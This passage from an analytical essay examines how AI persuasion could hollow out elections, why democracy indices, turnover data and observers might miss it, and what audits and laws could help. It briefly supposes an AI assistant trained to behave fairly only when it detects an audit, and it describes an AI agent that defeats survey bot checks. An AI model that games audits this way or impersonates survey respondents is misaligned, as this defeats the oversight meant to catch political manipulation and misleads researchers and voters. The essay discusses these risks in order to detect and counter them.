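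Fifteen of the 35 regimes in the book had become democracies by 2008, including nearly all of those with high linkage. Mexico, closely tied to the United States, fits the theory well. Malaysia fits less well, since Levitsky and Way had used its strong party and state to explain why the regime was so stable, though the old ruling party's return to government within two years of its defeat supports the theory a little. The theory also gives little reason to expect sixteen years of Orbán in Hungary, since an EU member has about as much linkage as a country can have, but it does fit the way he left.

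Outside pressure reached Hungarian voters mainly through the economy. The EU suspended part of the country's funding in 2022, and Folsz thinks this contributed to the stagnation. The European Parliament also refused to lift Magyar's immunity as a member, so Orbán's prosecutors couldn't bring a case against him. Some foreign influence favoured Orbán, as when the American vice-president, JD Vance, visited Budapest to praise him five days before the vote. The Centre for European Reform's *After the election* (2026) attributes the defeat mainly to domestic causes.

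AI could help a government present withheld money as foreign bullying, but it couldn't replace the money. Its effect on linkage is harder to predict, because an assistant built abroad may bring in outside information or may repeat claims its training data took from the government's newspapers.

### Prediction, surveillance and honest feedback

Rulers who punish criticism tend not to hear how badly things are going. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can solve this problem, even though it can process millions of messages and fear of punishment doesn't affect its output. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and any threshold will lead it to flag some harmless people or miss some dangerous ones, a problem they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

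A hypothetical example shows why better software doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 2,000 of a country's ten million adults are seriously organising against the government.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% of the rest) | 1,800 | 200 | About 200,000 |
| High (catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 800 | 1,200 | About 10,000 |

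Real organisers are rare, so even a small error rate in identifying them catches far more innocent people than organisers, and some of those innocent people become opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle of tightening and sudden loosening in China. Their main example is the abrupt end of the zero-Covid policy in December 2022. Beijing also receives distorted feedback, because local officials manipulate the figures on which it judges them and citizens move to coded language and private chats.

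Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, put more weight on what rulers have gained. AI gives them scale, speed and efficiency, and falling costs have made it affordable for poorer governments. The average score on the digital repression measure they use rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. But they also point to activists who use the same technologies to organise and expose corruption, and name Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh as places where that helped bring down a leader.

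The rise in repression has been measured, but AI's share in it is mostly inferred. There is even less evidence that AI has helped activists. Livestreamed rallies and independent journalism on YouTube helped them in Hungary, and smartphones and social media helped them in Nepal and Bangladesh. The two accounts are compatible, since an error-prone tool can still be useful to a government that previously had to read people's post by hand.

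Neither account applies neatly to persuasion, where mistakes do much less damage. Arresting 200,000 innocent people might start a revolt, but sending 200,000 unnecessary messages wastes very little money. A party that uses a chatbot to persuade voters can also learn from the conversations. If users complained every day about a closed clinic, the party would have better information than most autocrats get, at least until people suspected that the chatbot was reporting them.

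It would then have to do something about the clinic. Orbán knew from independent polls that he had been behind for more than a year, but he lacked economic growth, EU money and a reputation for honesty. A government that fixed what voters complained about would be winning votes in the ordinary way, which would make its elections less hollow.

### Governing by persuasion alone

Fidesz had most of the television news, access to public money, a helpful election commission and voters who feared reprisals, and it still lost by nearly 15 points. A government in scenario B would have only persuasion. It could perhaps make it less clear who was to blame for a bad economy and keep its opponents divided, but it would have much less control over its own insiders and no way to replace the money it lost. On this evidence, the fifth premise looks weak for a government that performs badly for a long time,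 though such a government might well survive one election it deserved to lose.

However, voters were in large part rejecting the system of control itself. Magyar campaigned against the whole system and its corruption, and Ésik (2026) credits him with winning over Orbán voters who were tired of it. In Malaysia, too, theft at the top became a leading issue. A government that relied on lawful persuasion wouldn't need to enrich friendly media owners or sack teachers for their politics, so it would give an opponent less to campaign against. AI conversation is also more persuasive than the broadcasts that failed in Hungary, and no government is yet known to have used it on a large scale to defend a bad record.

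In all three defeats, the incumbent needed to stay in power, but scenario C has no such incumbent. The private owner of a popular assistant doesn't have to answer for inflation or hold a party together. If voters remove a government over food prices, the owner needs only some influence over who replaces it. Hard times might even help the owner by weakening the party loyalties that make people difficult to persuade. In elections like Mexico's, Malaysia's or Hungary's, an owner could have got what it wanted by backing the winner.

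## What democracy indicators would detect

If the owner of an AI assistant had helped Fox, Mahathir or Magyar win office, political scientists would still have counted the result as a success for democracy, because an incumbent lost and power changed hands. The sixth premise is that existing checks would miss a hollow election or fail to stop it. Democracy ratings are one of those checks. Donors, journalists and researchers use them widely, often without looking at the questions they are based on.

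### How V-Dem calculates electoral democracy

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is the index of Dahl's guarantees that helps decide whether a country counts as a democracy. It has five components, each scored from 0 to 1. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology v16*, give the formula, which in shorter notation is

Index = ½(E × S × C × A × F) + ½(E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + F/4)

E stands for elected officials, S for the share of adults with the vote, C for clean elections, A for freedom of association, and F for freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. Elected officials and suffrage each count half as much as the others in the average because a country can score highly on them just by having the right formal rules.

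Half of the index comes from multiplying the components and half from averaging them, because scholars disagree about how the parts of democracy fit together. Multiplication treats every part as indispensable, as Schedler's chain does. If elections are fraudulent, it hardly matters that everyone can vote. Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues defend averaging with the example of Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but could organise, protest and read a free press. They think Switzerland was less undemocratic than Mussolini's Italy, where people without a vote had none of those freedoms. They saw no strong reason to prefer either method, so they weighted the two equally.

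Suppose a country scores 0.95 on everything, and then its score for freedom of expression drops to 0.70.

| | Weight in the average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1/8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Suffrage | 1/8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clean elections | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Freedom of association | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Freedom of expression | 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Product of all five | | 0.77 | 0.57 |
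| Weighted average | | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| **Index** | | **0.86** | **0.73** |

A loss of that size would alarm anyone who follows the country, but the index would stay well above 0.5, the threshold for democracy. If experts also lowered the clean elections score to 0.70, the index would still be 0.62. If the other four components stayed at 0.95, freedom of expression would have to fall to about 0.27 before the index dropped to 0.5.

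The American figures are close to those in this example. V-Dem's steering committee put the country's index at 0.84 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025, the largest fall of any country that year. Experts rescore the questions about elections only in election years, so a persuasive AI deployed the year after a vote could operate for most of a term before they reconsidered whether the country's elections were clean.

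### What V-Dem asks its experts

Experts can lower a score only if one of their questions covers what has gone wrong. V-Dem (2026) bases its freedom of expression component on eight questions, which cover censorship of the media, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, media bias, critical reporting, the range of views in print and broadcasting, academic and cultural expression, and ordinary people's freedom to discuss politics. A government that bought up television stations would do badly on several of these, but one that won people over in private chats and left journalists alone might do well on all eight.

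The questions on clean elections are no better suited to detecting AI persuasion. V-Dem's *Elections Report* describes a free and fair election as one without registration fraud, systematic irregularities, intimidation of the opposition, vote buying or violence, and AI can persuade voters without any of these. V-Dem also asks some experts how often governments and parties spread false or misleading claims on social media, but this is a separate survey whose answers don't enter the index.

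One question is broad enough to cover a hollow election. It asks whether an election was free and fair, taking into account everything before, during and after the vote. The lowest of its five answers is for elections whose official results had little to do with the "will of the people". An expert who believed that a chatbot had manufactured that will could give a low score, and a score of 2 or less would mean the country no longer counted as a democracy, whatever its index score. But the expert would have to know about the chatbot and decide that persuasion can make an election less free or fair. Another expert might reasonably call the election free and fair because the result matched how people voted.

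### Would control show up in who wins?

Researchers can look for control of elections without knowing how it works. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, point out that leaders capture the media or pack election commissions mainly to stay in office. If more leaders were succeeding, by subtle or crude methods, incumbents should be losing less often and winning by larger margins. Researchers can check this without judging whether a newspaper is biased.

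Little and Meng found no such trend. The share of elections that incumbent parties lost rose from 1980 to about 2000 and then stayed roughly level until 2020, when their data end. Winners of presidential elections took smaller shares of the vote than before, and winning parties took smaller shares of legislative seats. Leaders reached their term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade the limits in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear rise over the period. More journalists were jailed, but fewer were murdered. Average scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, declined modestly over the last decade of the data.

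Replying for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) argued that elected leaders now mostly weaken courts, media and civil society, which Little and Meng's figures barely cover. They added that successful autocrats avoid actions that are easy to document. An indicator may also stop working once governments know about it. For example, researchers have looked for fraud by checking whether certain digits appear too often in official results, but an official who reads their papers can randomise the digits.

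Knutsen and colleagues also think that objective and subjective measures are less distinct than they look. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, pairs of coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, and on as few as 58% for some questions. But it is usually obvious who lost an election, so the objection applies more to other parts of Little and Meng's index, such as whether a constitution contains term limits, which Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted in Turkey while centralising power.

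In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) observed that none of their critics disputed the flat rate of turnover. They asked why leaders aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights. They suggested that attempts at control may be backfiring, as happened to some extent when Chávez took RCTV off the air. In their original article, they also allowed that leaders may be governing worse and protecting themselves from the consequences, but said they knew of no evidence for this.

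This question applies more strongly to AI persuasion than to media capture. A chatbot that nobody suspects doesn't provoke the backlash that media capture does, so any votes it won should show up more clearly in election results.

However, global averages can hide incumbents' control over elections in many countries. Suppose incumbents normally lose a third of elections, roughly their rate in the 2000s, and one government in ten then becomes so secure that it loses only one election in fifty. The worldwide rate would drop from 33% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a researcher would need about 3,500 elections before the change and another 3,500 after it. The world holds fewer than a hundred national elections a year that the government could lose. Flat turnover is decent evidence against a very large shift towards control, and Little and Meng mostly claim no more than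 that, but it can't rule out hollow elections in fifteen or twenty countries.

Turnover is also a slow warning sign in any one country. Fidesz kept its majority in 2014, 2018 and 2022. An ordinary government with a one-in-three chance of losing each election would win three in a row about 30% of the time, so those wins alone were weak evidence of a problem. By 2022, V-Dem's experts had already stopped classing Hungary as a democracy. A lack of turnover can also be a false alarm. In Botswana, one party kept winning for nearly six decades while V-Dem rated the country a democracy.

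Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a statistical model on data from before 2000 to predict experts' scores from 26 observable facts, such as parties' vote shares and whether power had changed hands, and then applied it to later years. V-Dem's global average peaked at 0.531 in 2012 and fell to 0.494 by 2022. The average predicted by the model peaked at 0.553 in 2017 and then fell to 0.542. The observable facts therefore suggest a later and much smaller decline, which is within the model's margin of error.

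The model gave higher scores than V-Dem's experts did to Hungary, India and Turkey, among others. Weitzel and colleagues leave open whether the experts were too pessimistic or the observable facts were incomplete. For Hungary, at least, the experts look right. Election observers and researchers who studied state advertising documented the unfairness independently, and the observable facts didn't capture it.

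### Are the experts too gloomy?

Little and Meng suspect that years of alarming news have made experts harsher. Their formal version of the argument is simple:

Change in the average score = real change + change in the experts' shared outlook

V-Dem usually has at least five experts answer each question, and its statistical model adjusts for those who are consistently stricter than others. But if all the experts on a country became stricter together, the model would probably treat that as a real decline, as Knutsen and colleagues concede. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked newly recruited experts to score selected dates going back to 1900 as well as recent years, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

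Knutsen and colleagues looked for signs that experts had become more pessimistic in general and found few. General pessimism should have lowered most countries' scores a little on most questions. But from 2012 to 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Scores fell most often for censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society, and least often for the conduct of elections. Experts can revise their old scores when they submit new ones, but fewer than 1.4% did so in 2019 or later, and those who did weren't systematically more negative. This last test is weak, because an expert can score recent years more harshly without revising earlier scores.

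In 2024, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested the experts more directly by surveying 334 people who code for V-Dem (*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, 2025). Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers randomly chose about half to answer a question about global democracy before one about the country they knew best. The rest answered in the reverse order. If global pessimism affects how experts see individual countries, answering the global question first should have made the first group more negative about the country they knew best.

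| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Asked about the country first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The researchers included restaurants to see whether pessimism about democracy affected judgments of something unrelated, and apparently it did. They conclude that experts can keep global trends apart from the subject they know best. They may be right, but the range for democracy includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The experiment tested the effect of a momentary reminder, so it couldn't show whether experts had grown more pessimistic over the years, as Little and Meng's argument requires. Most of the researchers work with V-Dem, though they registered their main analyses in advance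 and thanked Little and Meng for comments on the design.

Marquardt and colleagues also used the experts' real V-Dem scores to estimate how much outlook matters. They simulated the typical change since 2012 in a country's rating on a single question, on a scale where the full range of answers is 1. The predicted change was −0.03 with a mostly pessimistic group like the one they surveyed and +0.04 with an equally optimistic one. They call this influence minor, and it is minor for a country that has dropped by 0.2. It looks larger beside the worldwide fall of about 0.04 in V-Dem's index, though that figure is for the whole index rather than a single question.

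Other evidence suggests that experts can become more positive as well as more negative. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that American experts' average rating of US democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that people who are more interested in rating democracy are more pessimistic about it.

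Pessimism among experts therefore seems unlikely to explain the large declines in particular countries, but it might explain part of the small global decline. Hollow elections raise a different problem, because even unbiased experts can't score private conversations they don't know about.

### The three scenarios under four kinds of monitoring

In scenario A, the government captures the media. In scenario B, the government persuades voters through AI while the press stays free. In scenario C, the owner of a popular AI assistant steers the results while parties alternate in office.

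| | V-Dem's experts | Turnover | Freedom House | Election observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Captured media | Likely to notice within a year or two | Reveals it slowly | Likely to notice | Likely to notice, by timing news coverage |
| B. Government's AI persuasion | Notice only if someone exposes it | Reveals it after several elections | Might notice that the opposition never gains | See spending and misuse of public money, but not the conversations |
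| C. Owner's AI persuasion | Unlikely to notice, and may raise their scores | Doesn't reveal it | Could mark it down under one question, if someone exposes it | Very unlikely to notice |

Freedom House has more suitable questions than V-Dem for scenarios B and C. It asks whether the opposition has a realistic chance of increasing its support or gaining power through elections, and whether forces outside politics dominate people's political choices. Its staff wrote the second question with armies, foreign powers and rich businessmen in mind, but the owner of an AI assistant would also count as such a force. But each question is worth at most four points out of 100, so a country where a company decided elections could lose all four points on one of them and still have an excellent score.

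Observers depend on what they can see or record. In Hungary, ODIHR could measure how long each party appeared on television and whether the tone was friendly. It has no comparable way to measure millions of conversations that differ from person to person. It also often sends only small teams, or none, to countries with a long record of clean elections. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2023* (2023) relies on experts who rate each election about a month after the polls close. They score media coverage and campaign finance separately, which could help in scenario B if the governing party's spending on AI became public.

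Scenario C could even improve a country's ratings. Little and Meng counted an incumbent's defeat as a point in favour of democracy in their index, and experts tend to be reassured when a government loses and leaves office. The experts may also use the same assistant that influenced the voters to look up unfamiliar details of an election.

### Why turnover could reveal scenario B but not scenario C

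To compare scenarios B and C, suppose two parties are evenly matched, and a government's record moves its vote up or down with a standard deviation of three points. A controller can add six points to that vote or subtract six. In scenario B, the controller always helps the government. In scenario C, the owner backs the government and the opposition equally often, for reasons unrelated to the government's record.

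| | Incumbent loses | Government with a good record wins | Government with a bad record wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Scenario B | 2% | 100% | 95% |
| Scenario C | 50% | 52% | 48% |

After enough elections, anyone can see that the government almost never loses in scenario B. Incumbents in scenario C lose exactly as often as they would with no controller. Little and Meng's question about why leaders aren't staying in power longer doesn't apply to scenario C, because the owner never wanted any particular leader to stay.

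Scenario C destroys the link between governing well and winning. Real elections never follow governments' records as closely as those in the "no controller" row, but the comparison suggests what else researchers could measure. Nobody has yet shown that the measures below would detect AI persuasion in a real election.

### Checking whether votes follow the economy

Researchers can compare economic growth more easily than any other part of a government's record. They could estimate how much growth usually adds to a governing party's vote, then see whether this effect weakens as people talk to AI more. It would weaken if a persuader worked hardest when the economy was weak, or convinced people that someone other than the government was to blame.

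But a persuader can control results without weakening the relationship. In the earlier worked example, voters punished a bad record by eight points whether the controller was weak or strong. So researchers would also have to examine the part of the vote that the economy doesn't explain. In scenario B, the government would do better than its record predicts in election after election. In scenario C, the unexplained part would favour whichever party had promised the owner what it wanted, so researchers would need to list the owner's interests before the results came in.

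A single country doesn't hold enough elections to show whether economic growth has come to affect votes less. Suppose each percentage point of growth adds one point to the government's vote share, growth varies with a standard deviation of two points, and everything else moves the vote with a standard deviation of five. Researchers would need about 390 elections before AI arrived and 390 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that the effect of growth had halved. They would do better with results from hundreds of districts, matched to local wages, prices and factory closures, although neighbouring districts tend to move together, so each adds less information than an independent result would.

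Ordinary party loyalty is the most likely cause of a false alarm. If voters become more hostile to the other side, they will stay with their own party through a recession, and the economy will affect their votes less even if AI has no influence. Votes may also stop following growth when coalition parties share the blame for a weak economy, or when a slump clearly came from abroad.

### Counting the sources of political conversation

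Before election results come in, researchers could measure who has the capacity to influence them. Competition regulators measure market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, and the same sum would work for political conversation. If ten owners each supplied a tenth of the conversation, the total would be 0.10. If one owner supplied half and ten others supplied 5% each, it would be about 0.28.

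The count has to go by owner and by underlying model, because several apps may run on one company's system. Five brands that rely on the same model would look like competition but might share the same slant. An owner's potential influence also depends on what else its audience follows. In *Media Power* (2018), the economist Andrea Prat measured an owner's potential influence by its share of each voter's attention, averaged across all voters. If two companies reach the same number of people, the one whose audience follows fewer other sources scores higher.

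Existing surveys of chatbot use don't measure how much political conversation each assistant handles. They report how many people use each assistant, and many people use several, mostly for cooking, homework and office work. To measure political conversation, researchers would need records from the companies or from volunteers who let software log what they do on their devices. The logs would have to include AI summaries in search results.

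This measure would wrongly flag any popular and honest source. A trusted public broadcaster can dominate a country's news for decades without deciding who wins its elections. High concentration shows only that an owner could steer many voters if it tried.

### Asking assistants matched questions

An audit can look for signs that an assistant's owner is trying to influence an election. Researchers ask the assistant pairs of questions that are identical except for the party, such as what each party's housing plan would do for renters. Judges who can't see the party names then rate how favourable each answer is. The Dutch privacy regulator ran a similar test of chatbots in 2025. Repeating the same questions every week would reveal a change just before an election, which is more suspicious than a long-standing slant.

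Auditing assistants takes much less work than looking for changes in votes. If an assistant favoured one party in 52% of question pairs instead of an unbiased 50%, researchers would need about 4,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, and software could ask that many in an afternoon.

Making the questions realistic is the hard part. Assistants may answer differently once they have stored a user's job, town and opinions, so auditors need accounts with long, believable histories and questions in the words voters use. Auditors also have to cover local contests and obscure policies, where an owner's interference would be most likely to go unnoticed. An owner could even train its assistant to give unbiased answers when it detected an audit, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to cut their emissions only during official tests.

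Audits are likely to raise false alarms because parties differ. If one party's housing plan is worse for renters, an honest assistant should describe it less favourably, and requiring equal praise would introduce a slant. Auditors can reduce this problem by including invented parties with identical plans, or by checking whether the assistant leaves out the same kind of fact for both sides. They can't remove it, because people disagree about which facts matter. An audit also shows only what the assistant tells people, not whether they believe it.

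### Following voters who don't use the assistant

The most direct evidence would come from following the same people over several years, with a randomly chosen group kept away from the persuasive AI. Kalla's eight-week experiment with a slanted chatbot is a small version of this. A longer study might give thousands of volunteers either the assistant they normally use or a version that independent researchers have checked for balance, then ask both groups how they voted. Comparing people who choose to use AI with those who choose not to wouldn't work, because the two groups already differ in age, education and politics.

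If researchers know how people voted last time, and those votes explain three quarters of the variation in current ones, they would need about 39,000 people per group to detect a half-point change in the vote, rather than the earlier figure of 157,000. That is still a very large survey. The assistant's owner could easily run it by giving some users a neutral version, but the owner also has the most reason to hide the results.

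A difference between the groups wouldn't prove manipulation, because an honest assistant can change votes too, like the nonpartisan guide in California and Texas. So the comparison group should get a balanced assistant rather than none. Even then, the two assistants might differ in ways unrelated to manipulation, such as how often they remind people to vote.

The study could also miss real influence. People in the comparison group still talk to friends, read posts and watch interviews that the slanted assistant has shaped. If the slant spread to everyone this way, the two groups would vote alike and the researchers would find no effect.

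### AI that answers surveys

Surveys have a further problem, which is that AI may be answering some of them. The political scientist Sean Westwood, in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), built an AI agent that answers questionnaires consistently with an invented person's age, income, education and opinions. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, trick questions meant to catch careless respondents and bots. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven major national polls before the 2024 American election.

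If a race is tied and 1% of survey answers are fakes favouring one candidate, that candidate's share rises to 50.5%. This half-point error is as large as the effect that a panel study would be trying to find. Most fake answers probably come from people who want the payment and don't care about the result, but a controller would have a reason to submit some too. False polls could hide a real shift in opinion, or make an unpopular government look secure enough to discourage its opponents.

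Random assignment gives some protection against fake respondents. If they enter both groups equally and answer the same way in each, they make a real difference look smaller but don't create one. They do more damage in ordinary polls, which have no second group for comparison. Official election results don't have this weakness, which is one reason to keep tracking turnover despite what it misses. The safest way to build a panel is to recruit people by post from a list of home addresses and interview some of them in person, but this costs far more than paying people to fill in an online questionnaire.

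## Safeguards that past cases suggest

An audit or a panel study might show that someone was steering an election, but some other institution would have to stop them. The best evidence about which institutions can do that comes from governments that once controlled elections and then lost that control. Mexico is especially useful because the PRI gave up its advantages one law at a time, and figures on money and airtime are available from both before and after the changes.

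### Who ran Mexico's elections

For most of the PRI's rule, the government oversaw its own elections. Klesner (1997), in *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System*, traces this to a 1946 law that gave government and party officials control of the federal electoral commission. The interior ministry could cancel a rival party's registration. Congress, where the PRI held well over 90% of the seats, confirmed the results.

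Mexico's Congress created a separate electoral institute in 1990, but the interior minister chaired it. The 1996 reform took away the minister's vote and left decisions to nine councillors from outside government, who needed the approval of two thirds of the lower house. It also moved electoral disputes to a tribunal within the federal courts. With these changes, the PRI lost its power to decide who could compete and who had won. Observers from the International Republican Institute (2000) attributed the new independence of the institute and the tribunal mainly to the 1996 reforms.

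Klesner argues that the PRI, the ruling party, agreed to this because it wanted its victories to look legitimate, and heavy fraud had stopped them looking that way. Over two decades, it conceded six reform laws, trying each time to give up as little as it could. *Mexico's Political Life*, a Los Angeles Times editorial written at the time of the last of these laws, complained that the PRI had abandoned its agreement with the other parties, restricted coalitions and kept the largest share of public money for itself. The PRI still lost its majority in the lower house the following July. Klesner attributes the loss to both the new rules and bad political conditions for the party, including an economic crisis, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

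### Money and airtime

The effect on money was large and quick.

| PRI's share of | 1988 | 1994 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding for parties | 82% | 50% | 41% | 30% |
| All reported party funding | – | 72% | 42% | 30% |
| Reported campaign spending | – | 70–78% | 36% | About a third |
| Campaign coverage on the main television newscasts | 92% | 37% | 27% | 28% |

The 1996 reform changed the formula for dividing public money among the parties to

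Party's share = 0.7 × its share of the last vote + 0.3 ÷ number of parties

The weights had been 0.9 and 0.1. With eight parties, a party with half the vote would have received 46% of the money under the old weights and 39% under the new ones, so changing the formula made only a modest difference. Replacing private money with public money mattered more. In 1994, private donations made up about three quarters of party funding, and the PRI collected 79% of them. The reform limited donations and raised public funding about fivefold after inflation.

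These are the amounts that parties reported. Investigators later found that the PRI's 2000 campaign had taken 500 million pesos from the state oil company through its workers' union, and the electoral institute fined the party twice that sum. Vicente Fox's winning campaign had taken about 91 million pesos from banned sources. The institute imposed its penalties after Fox had become president.

The reformers can claim less credit for the change in television coverage, most of which came before the 1996 law. The government sold its national network in 1993, and the new owners, trading as TV Azteca, raised their share of the audience from 2% to about 30% in three years. Televisa, the private near-monopoly that had long favoured the PRI, responded by giving officials less of its news time. In *Building the Fourth Estate* (2002), the political scientist Chappell Lawson attributes the change more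 to competition for viewers than to political reform. Civic groups and the electoral institute added pressure by timing the coverage and publishing the figures.

Measuring how much airtime each candidate gets misses some kinds of bias. Shortly before the 1994 election, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas addressed hundreds of thousands of people at a university in Mexico City. Televisa reported the rally but showed only close shots of him at the microphone, so viewers never saw the crowd. Counting how often an AI assistant mentions each party could miss similar bias.

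A later reform provides stronger evidence. In 2007, Mexico banned anyone from buying campaign advertisements on radio and television, and the electoral authority now allocates the airtime (Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies, 2024). In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2018) compared neighbouring precincts that heard different mixes of party advertisements because some picked up radio signals from across a state border. Advertisements on AM radio won votes for the two main opposition parties of the PRI era but not for the PRI. They worked best where voters knew little about politics and one party dominated.

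So equal airtime can help challengers in a dominant party's strongholds. But the rule covered only broadcasting, and International IDEA says it hastened Mexican campaigns' move to the internet. Officials could also still reward friendly outlets with government advertising, which WAN-IFRA (2015), an association of news publishers, described as the more common tool of indirect censorship in Mexico.

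### Honest counts and divided ownership

Independent vote counts guard against fraud. Volunteers collect the results from some or all polling stations and add them up before the government can alter the total. When Chile's military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on his own rule in 1988, the opposition's count showed that he had lost, and the head of the air force admitted it to reporters before the government did. In the best measurement of the effect of monitoring, the 2011 Moscow experiment, observers lowered the governing party's recorded vote by about 11 points. An independent count would be useless against AI persuasion, because it would correctly show that officials had counted the votes honestly.

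Limits on media ownership make it harder for a government to buy silence. The economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat model this in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006). If every other outlet has agreed to hide a scandal, the last one would have an exclusive, so the government must pay each outlet roughly what that exclusive would be worth. If it is worth $1 million, silencing two independently owned outlets costs $2 million and silencing ten costs $10 million. The prices that Peruvian channel owners charged Vladimiro Montesinos fit this reasoning.

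The evidence that ownership limits loosen political control is weaker than the evidence on money or fraud. Mexico got its second private network through a sale rather than an ownership limit. Governments can also use such laws against their critics. Argentina's 2009 media law capped the number of licences a company could hold, and the company with the most to lose was Clarín, which had recently fallen out with the government.

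### What would the equivalents be for AI?

Mexico could divide airtime among parties because broadcasters need licences and each day has a fixed number of slots. Private conversations with AI assistants have no such slots. The nearest equivalent would be to require popular assistants to consult every party's published programme when someone asks about an election, and to forbid their owners from selling any party better treatment. Giving each party money for its own chatbot would do less, because models are already cheap and voters' attention is scarce.

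Labels would have to disclose more than the fact that a chatbot is automated, because people in the telephone experiment knew they were talking to an AI and their views shifted anyway. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people resisted a chatbot more when told it was biased against their party, which suggests that a label should name whoever pays for the chatbot and say which side it supports. Such a label would mostly deal with the covert form of scenario B, in which a party's chatbot poses as a neutral adviser.

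Researchers can already audit assistants by asking matched questions about rival parties. A law could let them do this without the company's permission and require the results to be published before voting starts. Accuracy might be a better standard to enforce than balance, since auditors can check facts more easily than they can agree on what is fair. In experiments, an instruction to stick to accurate claims weakened false persuasion, though it wouldn't stop an owner from choosing which true facts to mention.

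Separating AI owners from governments and parties would mean banning officials from owning an AI assistant, and banning public contracts that depend on how an assistant talks about politics. The rule would have to be broad enough to cover someone like Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then worked in the administration while he controlled both X and Grok. But even a strict separation would leave an owner's private opinions untouched, and scenario C requires only those.

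The last equivalent is access to records. A company could keep a dated log of every change to its assistant's instructions, along with a sample of its political answers, for approved researchers to study in a secure setting. Those records would have quickly shown what happened when Grok began talking about South Africa. Users' conversations need more protection, because a government that obtained them could identify its opponents by name. Researchers would have to work from totals and anonymous samples, and even those carry some risk.

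### Rules in the European Union

EU law contains versions of several of these ideas in its regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025. Paid political messages must carry a notice that names the sponsor and the election they concern. Advertisers may not target people by profiling their ethnicity, religion or political opinions, and sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political messages in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of a company's yearly turnover.

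The most visible effect was Meta and Google's decision to stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Fidesz then moved its campaign from paid posts to unpaid ones, just as Mexico's campaigns had moved online when broadcasting rules tightened.

A party's chatbot probably falls under the advertising rules, since they cover messages that a political actor pays to spread. The rules fit much less well when an assistant's owner quietly slants its answers, because nobody pays the owner to do so.

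Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) suggests that manipulating voters could be serious enough to count. That seems right in principle, but a prosecutor would have to show that a voter who changed parties after a chat had suffered significant harm, and courts don't usually treat a changed vote as harm to the voter.

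The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence elections or how people vote. Developers of such systems must document them, manage their risks and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. On either timetable, it is too early to judge them by their enforcement. The intended-use test is a bigger problem than the date. It covers a chatbot that a party builds to win votes, but it may not cover a general assistant, because the owner can truthfully say that people use it for tasks such as recipes and homework. A separate duty, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious, was due to apply from August 2026.

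For scenario C, the Digital Services Act may prove more useful than either of these laws. Very large platforms and search engines have to assess the risks they pose to elections, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in late 2025. A service takes on these duties only after the Commission formally designates it, however, and the law was written with posts and search results in mind. [sic]

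Enforcement so far has concerned social media. In December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over how it handled the risks to Romania's presidential election.

### Brazil's rules for October 2026

Brazil has gone further than the EU in restricting what AI assistants may say about candidates. Its Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and writes many of their rules, adopted Resolution 23.755 in March 2026. Chatbots may not recommend, rank or give opinions about candidates, even when a user asks, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). Campaigns must label AI-made material. A candidate can be disqualified over deepfakes, and platforms share liability if they fail to remove illegal content, The Rio Times reports.

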